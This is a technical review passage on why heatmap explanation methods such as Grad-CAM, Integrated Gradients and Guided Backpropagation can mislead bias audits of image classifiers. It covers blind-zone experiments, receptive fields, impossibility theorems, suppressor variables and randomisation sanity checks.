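To test whether the problem persists after training, they modified VGG-16, keeping its last feature maps at 14 by 14 cells. They permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. The remaining five rows still draw on pixels some way below them, so the part of the image that cannot affect the output is only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image. After training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes,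 the network was still reasonably accurate. It classified 66.5 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the restriction.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the blind zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to produce more natural scenes of one animal on top of another. They measured the heat in the blind zone with the ratio

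$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \text{map in the blind zone} \rVert_2}{\lVert \text{whole map} \rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The table gives the average ratio for eight methods, as a percentage.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with more active cells counting more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
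| Grad-CAM++ | Average positive gradient, adjusted using higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | Score when the feature map is used as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score when the feature map is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights chosen to keep the score of the masked image high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern shared by the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
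| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A faithful map would have a ratio of zero, because nothing in the blind zone can affect the output. The ratio is the square root of the blind zone's share of the map's squared values, not its share of the total heat. A uniform map would score about 49 per cent, since the blind zone covers 24 per cent of the image and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49. Grad-CAM's 22.7 per cent is less than half of that and corresponds to about 5 per cent of the map's squared values. EigenCAM's result is about as bad as a uniform map's. Grad-CAM's ratio also varied greatly between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points on STACK-MIX.

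Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients but still put nearly as much heat in the blind zone as Grad-CAM, so gradients are not the cause of the problem. The seven methods with non-zero ratios all apply one weight to an entire feature map. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of this family of methods, reports that Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did better than Grad-CAM in a comparison on VGG-16 that inserted and deleted pixels. Changing how a method calculates the weights can evidently improve its maps without removing this fault. A method can also have this fault and still pass randomisation tests, as Grad-CAM did in Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 study.

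The experiment was deliberately difficult because a second animal of the same species strongly activates the feature maps that matter for the class. Grad-CAM would probably have highlighted an empty patch of floor in the blind zone less strongly. The same difficulty can arise in an audit, because a network first trained on everyday photographs may have filters that respond to faces or lettering, whether or not its final layers use them for the new task. Tong and Kagal's models had frozen convolutional layers of this kind, so it is plausible that some of their balanced model's maps highlighted faces the model ignored.

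### What HiResCAM does not fix

HiResCAM correctly showed no heat in the blind zone, the 24 per cent of the image outside the network's reach, but it left the whole bottom 61 per cent blank. Pixels in the band above the blind zone, about 37 per cent of the image, could affect the score but could never appear hot. If a hospital tag in that band influenced the prediction, the heat would appear higher up, over whatever happened to be there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this in the full paper, but their shorter version for the 2025 IJCAI conference, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, reports only the zero heat in the blind zone.

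This happens because HiResCAM's guarantee is about cells in a feature map, while an inspector looks at pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the assumption that connects them: CAM treats each cell as if it stood for the pixels at the same position in the image. In fact, the area that can affect a cell, called its receptive field, is usually much larger. It grows with every layer. If a cell depends on $r$ neighbouring values in one layer, and that layer was produced by filters of width $k$ moving in steps of $s$, then it depends on

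$$s \, r + (k - s)$$

values in the layer before. For example, a cell that depends on three values in a layer whose filters are three wide and move in steps of two depends on $2 \times 3 + (3 - 2) = 7$ values in the previous layer.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculated the receptive fields of common networks in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. One cell at the end of VGG-16 can depend on a square 212 pixels wide, nearly the full width of a 224-pixel image. In ResNet-50 the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, so a cell near the centre can depend on the entire image, but the heatmap displays its value over a patch about 32 pixels wide. The highlighted area may therefore be some distance from the pixels responsible, even when Grad-CAM gives every cell exactly the right value, as it does for a ResNet.

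The displacement is usually smaller than these figures suggest. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that pixels near the centre of a receptive field matter much more than those near the edge, because they can reach the cell through many more paths. Influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. In a network for labelling street scenes, the receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the part with a noticeable effect was about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after. The width after training is still about nine times the 16-pixel distance between neighbouring cells.

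This displacement can make a biased model look sound in a bias audit, because the heat from a tag may fall on the lung next to it. It can also make a sound model look biased, because heat over a tag may come from a cell that responds to the collarbone beside it. Some networks, such as DeepLab, produce stranger patterns. DeepLab's filters skip over pixels at regular intervals, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that its CAM maps have a checkerboard pattern even when the image contains only one object in one place. The textbook adds that it is unclear whether cells correspond to pixels at all in transformers, a newer type of network.

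Coarse grids cause further problems. ResNet-50's final maps have only 7 by 7 cells, so a tag 20 pixels wide may share a cell with part of the shoulder, and no way of weighting the feature maps can separate the two. Enlarging the map to fit the image creates smooth shading between cells but adds no information. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) concludes that, in similar maps from models that compare image regions with learned examples, any gradual change in colour is probably an artefact of the enlargement. So an inspector should not read much into whether the peak of a blob falls just inside or just outside a tag.

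Blurring and coarse grids affect heatmaps of small objects most. *On Thin Ice* (2025), which studies the detection of animals in aerial photographs, uses HiResCAM and a similar method, LayerCAM, because neither averages over the whole feature map. This avoids one source of blurring but leaves the grid size unchanged. *FeatUp* (2024) instead enlarges the feature maps from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 cells before computing the heatmap. This improved the heatmaps on two standard measures of how much the highlighted region affects the output. However, a finer grid doesn't ensure that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it.

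*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes spreading each cell's value over the image in a bell-shaped patch that matches the area the cell mainly draws on. The resulting map shows more accurately where the evidence could have come from, but it can't show which part of that area the evidence came from. A more direct solution is to train the network so that its cells depend mainly on the pixels beneath them. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) does this for models that use learned examples, by penalising a model during training if its map changes when all but the most strongly highlighted part of the image is hidden. This is of little use to someone auditing a finished model, because retraining would produce a different model.

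## Mathematical limits on reading importance from a heatmap

Integrated Gradients and SHAP avoid the Grad-CAM family's fault of averaging the gradients, and their scores add up exactly to the change in the model's output. Even so, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that such scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves.

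### The impossibility theorems

The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, or from the average output over several baselines. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of other models, its attributions are the sum of theirs. The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, roughly one whose functions can bend freely between the baseline and the image. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

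A model with one input is enough to see the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1, whatever the function does in between. Three functions that fit are:

- a straight line with slope 1/2;
- Sundararajan and colleagues' flat function, which reaches 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there;
- a function that climbs to 3 at $x = 1$ and then falls with slope −2.

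If each function continues in the same direction, raising the input slightly above 2 increases the output of the straight line, leaves that of the flat function unchanged and lowers that of the third. All three have the same attribution. The argument also applies to any model with more inputs that adds up a separate function of each one, because linearity makes Integrated Gradients and SHAP score each input by its own function alone.

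Now take any rule that reads the attributions and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether raising this input would raise the score. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a "yes" among the models for which "yes" is correct, and its specificity is the lowest probability of a "no" among the others. If two models have the same attributions but different correct answers, the rule says "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both. Its sensitivity is then at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$, so

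$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1.$$

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at answering questions about a model's behaviour near a given input. They applied this result to identifying spurious features.

In the one-input example, the attributions correctly give the effect of resetting the input to its baseline. But when inputs interact, they can get even that effect wrong. For example, a simplified pneumonia classifier might have only two inputs, a hospital tag and a shadow on the lung, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The X-ray has both, the baseline has neither, and the classifier scores the X-ray 1 and the baseline 0.

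| Model | Attribution to the tag | Score with the tag removed | Score with only the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: $\mathrm{ReLU}(t + s - 1)$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Averages them: $(t + s)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Needs either: $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t - s)$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Here $t$ is the tag and $s$ is the shadow. The two inputs are interchangeable in all three models, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP split the score equally between them. But removing the tag lowers the score by 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on the model. The most dangerous model is the one that needs only one of the two features. It would give a healthy patient with a tag the full pneumonia score, but removing the tag from this X-ray would not reveal that.

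### Whether the theorems cover Grad-CAM

The theorems do not cover Grad-CAM because it is not complete. *GRALIS* (2026) lists SHAP and Integrated Gradients as complete, but not Grad-CAM or LIME. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) makes the same criticism of CAM, Grad-CAM's predecessor. Grad-CAM fails completeness partly because of its final ReLU, which left a blank map in the earlier example of a tag that raised the score by 6. Grad-CAM also scores cells of a feature map rather than pixels. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes this point about Grad-CAM++ when explaining why that method does not fit the paper's axioms.

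The theorems do not cover Grad-CAM, but it has the same underlying problem. The two small networks compared earlier had the same Grad-CAM map, although only one used the bottom-left cell, so no rule based only on the map can correctly determine whether each network used that cell.

Networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer are a partial exception. In these networks, the cell values before the ReLU sum to the score, apart from a constant. The step from cells to score is linear, so it falls outside the rich model classes that the theorems cover. For a linear model, dividing an input's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the input's weight, which determines how the score responds to that input. The theorems therefore don't rule out reading the importance of cells in such a network, though the step from pixels to cells is still as complicated as in other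 networks.

The limit also does not apply to the plain gradient, because its values need not sum to a particular total. The three one-input functions have different gradients (1/2, 0 and −2), which correctly describe the effect of very small changes to the input. But covering a hospital tag is a large change, so the gradient may not predict its effect.

### Later results on complex models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the negative results to gradients. They start from all the functions a model might be, and keep those that give the observed prediction, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Then they keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. They call the explanation informative if this second step makes the set less complex:

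$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

$R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a set can fit random labels on $n$ points. By this standard, an edge detector's picture is useless for inspecting a model, because it is the same for every possible model. An "explanation" that just repeats the prediction is equally useless, even though it is perfectly faithful.

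A gradient is highly informative about a linear model, since the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. But if the function may also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at one point could come entirely from a wiggle, so the gradient is no longer informative. Gradients are also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. They become informative again if the function's steepness and curvature are limited. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. A developer could also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues consider current explanations of individual predictions meaningless for auditing unless they come with such assurances.

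That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports for image classifiers. The paper deals with tabular data and leaves images to future work. The class of all differentiable functions also includes many that no training procedure would produce, so how much the result applies to trained networks depends on how irregular they are. The paper cites evidence that this irregularity matters for images. Ordinary classifiers often have noisy gradients, while classifiers trained to withstand small changes to the image often have gradients that people can interpret.

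Every spurious signal involves correlated features, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (leaving no pair undecided). The paper includes a version of the proof checked in Lean. If a tag and a lung shadow nearly always occur together, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on the tag and the other on the shadow. A ranking that stays the same across both models must be wrong about one of them. The result matters less for auditing one finished model, because the ranking only has to fit that model. But one model's heatmaps can't establish which features another model trained on the same data would use.

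### Features that cancel noise

A heatmap can be right about the model and still mislead someone who uses it to judge the data. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with two features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta,$$

where $z$ is the label, either 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is noise unrelated to it. A linear model with weights 1 and −1 recovers the label perfectly, because $x_1 - x_2 = z$. The feature $x_2$ is called a suppressor variable. It contains no information about the label by itself, but the model needs it to remove the noise from $x_1$.

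In an X-ray, $x_1$ might be the brightness of a patch of lung and $x_2$ the brightness of an empty corner. Both depend on the exposure, but disease changes only $x_1$.

| Patient | Exposure | Lung patch | Corner | Lung minus corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Healthy | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Sick | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The lung patch alone is not enough to tell sick patients from healthy ones, since the healthy patient at high exposure has a brighter lung than the sick patient at low exposure. Subtracting the corner's brightness from the lung's corrects for exposure. A plain gradient map, which shows only the size of each weight, scores the corner and the lung equally. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the lung 6 and the corner −5 for the X-ray in the top row.

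These maps are faithful. If someone blanked out the corner for the healthy patient at high exposure, the score would go from −1 to 4 and the model would call the patient sick. But an inspector would be wrong to infer dataset bias from the highlighted corner, because the corner is equally bright for sick and healthy patients. Rebalancing the data, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with doctors and nurses, would not help. Covering the corner would strengthen the inspector's mistaken belief, because it would show that the model does rely on the corner. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare the corner's brightness between the two classes. The highlight could still be a useful warning, because the model would fail at a hospital whose software blackens the corners.

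A suppressor can even outweigh the feature that carries the information. In a more general version, Wilming and colleagues give the two features correlated noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}.$$

With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, the weights are about 0.44 for the informative feature and 0.90 for the suppressor. Keeping only the highest-scoring features would therefore not remove the suppressor.

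Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common methods give in this setting. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all gave the suppressor a non-zero score when the noise was correlated. So did two procedures that delete or shuffle a feature and measure the loss of accuracy. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used statistics of the training data as well as the model. One of them scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For the four X-rays above, this covariance is 1 for the lung and 0 for the corner.

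The right score for the corner depends on what the map is meant to show. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and by that definition the corner should get zero. But the model uses the corner, so a map of the model's computation should give it a nonzero score, and one map can't meet both standards.

The distinction matters especially for social biases. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use an attribute only to remove the variation it causes in other, informative features. For example, a medical model might use signs of a patient's sex to correct a measurement that differs between men and women. Its heatmap could look the same as that of a model that treats sex as evidence of disease.

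No one knows how often suppressors distort real heatmaps. Wilming and colleagues studied a linear model with two features, and they do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same failure in many methods in simulations, but it calls the practical effect hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tries to reduce the scores of suppressors in more complex models.

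### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Mathematical analysis shows that Guided Backpropagation maps are largely filtered copies of the photograph. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

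The cause is the extra ReLU in the backward pass. Take a patch of two pixels, one bright and one dark, written $(1, 0)$. Suppose the filters that respond to it are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and that the network has two copies of each, one that counts for the class with weight 1 and one that counts against it with weight −1. The plain gradient adds all four with their weights, and they cancel to $(0, 0)$. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weights and adds the rest:

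$$(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0).$$

This is the original patch, twice as bright. In general, a filter responds only if it partly matches the patch. Adding many random filters that match the patch, with positive weights, cancels their differences and leaves the patch. Doing this for every patch redraws the whole image. With random weights, the plain gradient produces only noise.

Training changes the Guided Backpropagation map but does not make it explain the class. Early filters in a trained network mostly respond to edges, so smooth patches drop out, and later convolutional layers remove much of the background, leaving a clean outline of the object. In VGG-16, the later fully connected layers have little influence on this outline. When Nie and colleagues replaced those layers' trained weights with random ones, the map hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so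 that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more with the plain gradient than with Guided Backpropagation.

In a bias audit, Guided Backpropagation could therefore outline the letters of a hospital tag because they have sharp edges, even if the model's final layers ignore the tag. The maps for "healthy" and "pneumonia" would probably show the same letters. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from these maps, so crisp lettering in its output is not additional evidence that the model relies on the tag.

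The analysis does not extend to every method that uses backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) studied a related fault, in which the backward signal ends up pointing in nearly the same direction whatever the output. It found that this can happen only when a method modifies the backpropagation rule, and Grad-CAM uses the true gradient instead.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the input-recovery proof to several other modified backpropagation rules, including a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation. They also weakened its assumptions, so the random weights don't have to follow a bell curve as long as they favour no direction.

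However, they dispute the conclusion that such maps are unrelated to the model's decisions. They argue that the maps show the image information the model uses, rather than a score for each pixel. To test this, they fed the maps back into a trained network as if they were images. Predictions were more often correct when the network's weighted final features stayed close to those for the original image. This suggests that the maps keep information relevant to the decision. But a tag could survive the convolutional layers and appear in the map without contributing to the class score, so the result gives little support for using Guided Backpropagation to test for bias.

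### Worst cases and direct questions

The impossibility theorems are about worst cases, so two models with identical attributions but different behaviour are enough to defeat a rule for inferring behaviour from attributions. The theorems do not show how often such pairs occur among networks trained on real images, where a heatmap could still be right far more often than chance. Separately, developers can deliberately alter models so that their heatmaps mislead.

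*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that each common failure comes from using a method for a question it was not designed to answer. Integrated Gradients, for instance, gives no definite answer until someone chooses a baseline. On this view, the remedy is to state the question before choosing the method. This fits the theorems well but is less useful to an inspector who wants to know whether anything is wrong with a model.

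Once the question is precise, running the model on altered inputs often answers it more reliably than a heatmap. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many complex attribution methods. In the example with the tag and the lung shadow, one evaluation without the tag distinguishes all three models, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot do.

This requires knowing what to alter. Someone who doesn't know could cover each cell of a 14 by 14 grid in turn, which takes 196 evaluations per image. But if either the tag or the shadow is enough for a high score, covering only one of them leaves the score high. Testing every pair of cells would take another 19,110 evaluations and could still miss a larger tag or shadow. A heatmap needs only one backward pass and can suggest where to start, if it depends on what the model has learned.

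## Randomisation tests of saliency methods

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two "sanity checks" to test whether a heatmap depends on what a model has learned. Both compare a trained model's heatmap with one for the same image from a model that has learned nothing useful. If the two look the same, the method cannot reveal what the trained model learned, including any bias.

### Randomising weights and labels

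The first test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers. Its cascading form starts with the layer that produces the class scores and works back towards the image, randomising each layer in turn until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, one per block of layers, and computed new heatmaps after each step. They also randomised single layers and left the others intact, to find out which layers each method's maps depended on. Besides Inception v3, they used small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

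In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Since nothing in the images predicted these labels, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a medical model's maps stayed the same when it was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

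The second test requires training a new network. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on the images of digits and clothes, so its results come from much simpler images than photographs or X-rays.

### How to measure whether two maps are alike

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity between maps. Two were based on the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and correlates the two rankings. They computed it with signed scores and with absolute values, which treat strong evidence for a class the same as strong evidence against it. For ImageNet, they added the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of their edges, and the structural similarity index (SSIM).

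SSIM compares the maps through a small window, here five pixels wide, that slides across both. For the windows $A$ and $B$ at one position, it is

$$\frac{c + 2\, m_A m_B}{c + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{d + 2\, v_{AB}}{d + v_A + v_B},$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average scores in the two windows, $v_A$ and $v_B$ their variances, $v_{AB}$ the covariance between them, and $c$ and $d$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over all positions, and identical maps score 1.

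Adebayo and colleagues compared real heatmaps with random noise to learn what a low similarity score looks like. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures. They reported this comparison for the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all of which score individual pixels, but not for Grad-CAM.

### Results by method

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
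|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes substantially | Looks random |
| Grad-CAM | Changes visibly, but SSIM stays high | More disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Still show the digit |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs scramble | Digit remains, signs change |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass the randomisation tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Backpropagation failed most clearly. For an image of a bird, it produced nearly the same map from an Inception v3 with completely random weights as from the trained one. For a model that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, its maps from trained and random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

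Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were harder to judge. The bird was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomised, and the SSIM, the HOG measure and the rank correlation of absolute values all stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone looking at the picture could easily have missed how much the scores had changed.

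Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. In the SSIM results for Inception v3, Grad-CAM has among the highest scores, close to Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. By SSIM alone, Grad-CAM would look about as insensitive to the model as those two methods. Adebayo and colleagues mention this result only in a caption.

A likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are smooth. Inception v3's last feature maps have 8 by 8 cells, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide in the enlarged heatmap, while the SSIM window is only five pixels wide. Both maps are therefore nearly flat in most windows, which makes the variances and the covariance close to zero and the second fraction in the formula close to $d / d = 1$. The first fraction is also close to 1 if both windows are about equally bright. Two Grad-CAM maps with their hottest spots in different corners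 could therefore get a fairly high score, because much of the remaining area matches. A bias audit depends on where the hottest spot is, so SSIM is a poor measure for judging Grad-CAM.

### The edge-detector comparison

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an edge detector's output. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which changed least in the randomisation tests, also resembled that output most. The researchers also blacked out everything in an image except its edges and computed the maps again. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much as they had for the full image.

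A very small network is enough to produce such a picture without training. It slides one 3 by 3 filter across the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results to get the score. The gradient for a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $w$ is the filter and $a$ is 1 wherever the ReLU lets the filter's output through and 0 elsewhere. The gradient therefore depends only on the pattern of ones and zeros around the pixel. In an even area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. Near an edge it changes.

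The effect is easy to see in one dimension. Take the arbitrary filter $(-1, 3, -1)$ and a row of pixels that jumps from 1 to 5:

| Pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The filter's output is negative just before the jump, so the ReLU sets it to zero. The gradient is 1 in both uniform regions, although one is five times as bright as the other. It differs from 1 only around the jump, even though the network is untrained.

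Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the same principle applies to deeper networks. The example can't be the whole explanation, because it uses the plain gradient, which passed the tests on Inception v3. Nie and colleagues' proof that Guided Backpropagation approximately recovers the input image is a better explanation for that method.

### Signs and the outline of the image

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published a first version of the weight test in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. It reported that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

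Randomisation tests that count every pixel can overstate how similar a trained network's saliency maps are to a random network's. About 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between the maps. If half of the pixels are shared zeros and the rest have positive scores, two otherwise unrelated maps have a rank correlation of more than 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4.

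Most of what remained came from the method's formula, which multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. Without using a network, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digits by two sets of random numbers and found an average correlation of 0.42 between the two sets of products.

The second choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation dropped to zero. Sundararajan and Taly also drew maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours, and parts of a figure 8 switched colour as the network became random. They point out that rescaling each map to full brightness hides another change, since the scores of a randomised network sum to almost zero.

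The fuller 2018 study added signed correlations and two-colour maps to address these objections, and it confirmed that randomising the weights scrambles the signs. But the outline of the object stayed visible. The scores of Integrated Gradients therefore do depend on the trained weights, but the usual way of displaying them can hide this. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy, and they agreed that visualisation needs more work because people look at the pictures and not the numbers. The failure is therefore a real problem for anyone who audits a model by looking at heatmaps, although better colours would reduce it.

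Leaving out the multiplication by the input removes much of the outline. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared Integrated Gradients with and without it on an Inception network. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was almost half that of the usual version. The digit also disappeared from these maps on MNIST networks trained on random labels. The evidence for photographs comes from only about ten images. In a model that judges whether a sentence is positive, both versions changed after randomisation, so the failure on images doesn't carry over to text.

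The multiplication isn't clearly a mistake, though *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls it strange. A correct map of what each pixel adds to a linear model's score has to look somewhat like the image, and Integrated Gradients would lose its completeness without the multiplication. But a viewer can't tell how much of the map comes from the image and how much from the model. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing maps with and without the multiplication and comparing them, which takes little compute.

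### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a trained and a random network may produce the same map because the task leaves only one relevant region to highlight. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network that responds to the strokes will yield a map of the digit, and so will a trained network that reads it. The match is therefore not evidence against the attribution method. Many ImageNet photographs are similar, with one centred object that also determines the label.

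Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose comparing the maps over every task $t$ to which the image $x$ might belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \Pr(t \mid x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ a model trained on the task and $M'$ a random one. The original test looks only at the natural task. They designed others in which the correct map would differ from a random network's:

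- In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- In another, some images contained a rectangle or an empty circle next to the digit. One network learned to name the digit and a second to name the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy.
- In a third, each image joined two small photographs, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from the first group of classes determined the label. The network reached about 77 per cent accuracy.

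Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. In the example maps, it highlighted the digit for the network trained on digits and the shape for the network trained on shapes. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map was positive only on the espresso, whereas a random network's map covered both. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer Guided Backpropagation.

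Their result refutes the strongest reading of the 2018 study, that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. The images in the digit-and-shape task also resemble an X-ray with a hospital tag beside the lung, which makes the task more relevant to dataset bias than a photo of a single centred bird. But the evidence consists of example images, without a similarity score or a count of how often the maps were right.

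The result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that the final layers hardly affect the map, because training on two competing objects can cause the convolutional layers to suppress one of them.

An inspector can't choose the task, so if the maps for her model and images look the same with random weights, she can't learn anything about that model from them, even if the method works on other tasks. Yona and Greenfeld's criterion is also easy to meet, because a clear difference on one contrived task can make $\Lambda$ non-zero. They acknowledge that the criterion may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

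### Noisy maps and half-random networks

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the tests favour noisy maps. They found that Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly when networks were randomised from the top down. But these methods clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction.

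This is partly due to the SSIM formula. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the second fraction shrinks to $d / (d + v_A + v_B)$, which is tiny unless the patches are nearly flat. Binder and colleagues proved that, if the expected covariance can't be negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get an almost perfect score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods have an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the model.

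A faithful map should also reflect the lower layers, which are still trained after top-down randomisation of a few layers. If those lower layers don't respond to a stretch of open water, no layer above them can use it, whether trained or randomised, so the water should be blank in the maps from before and after randomisation.

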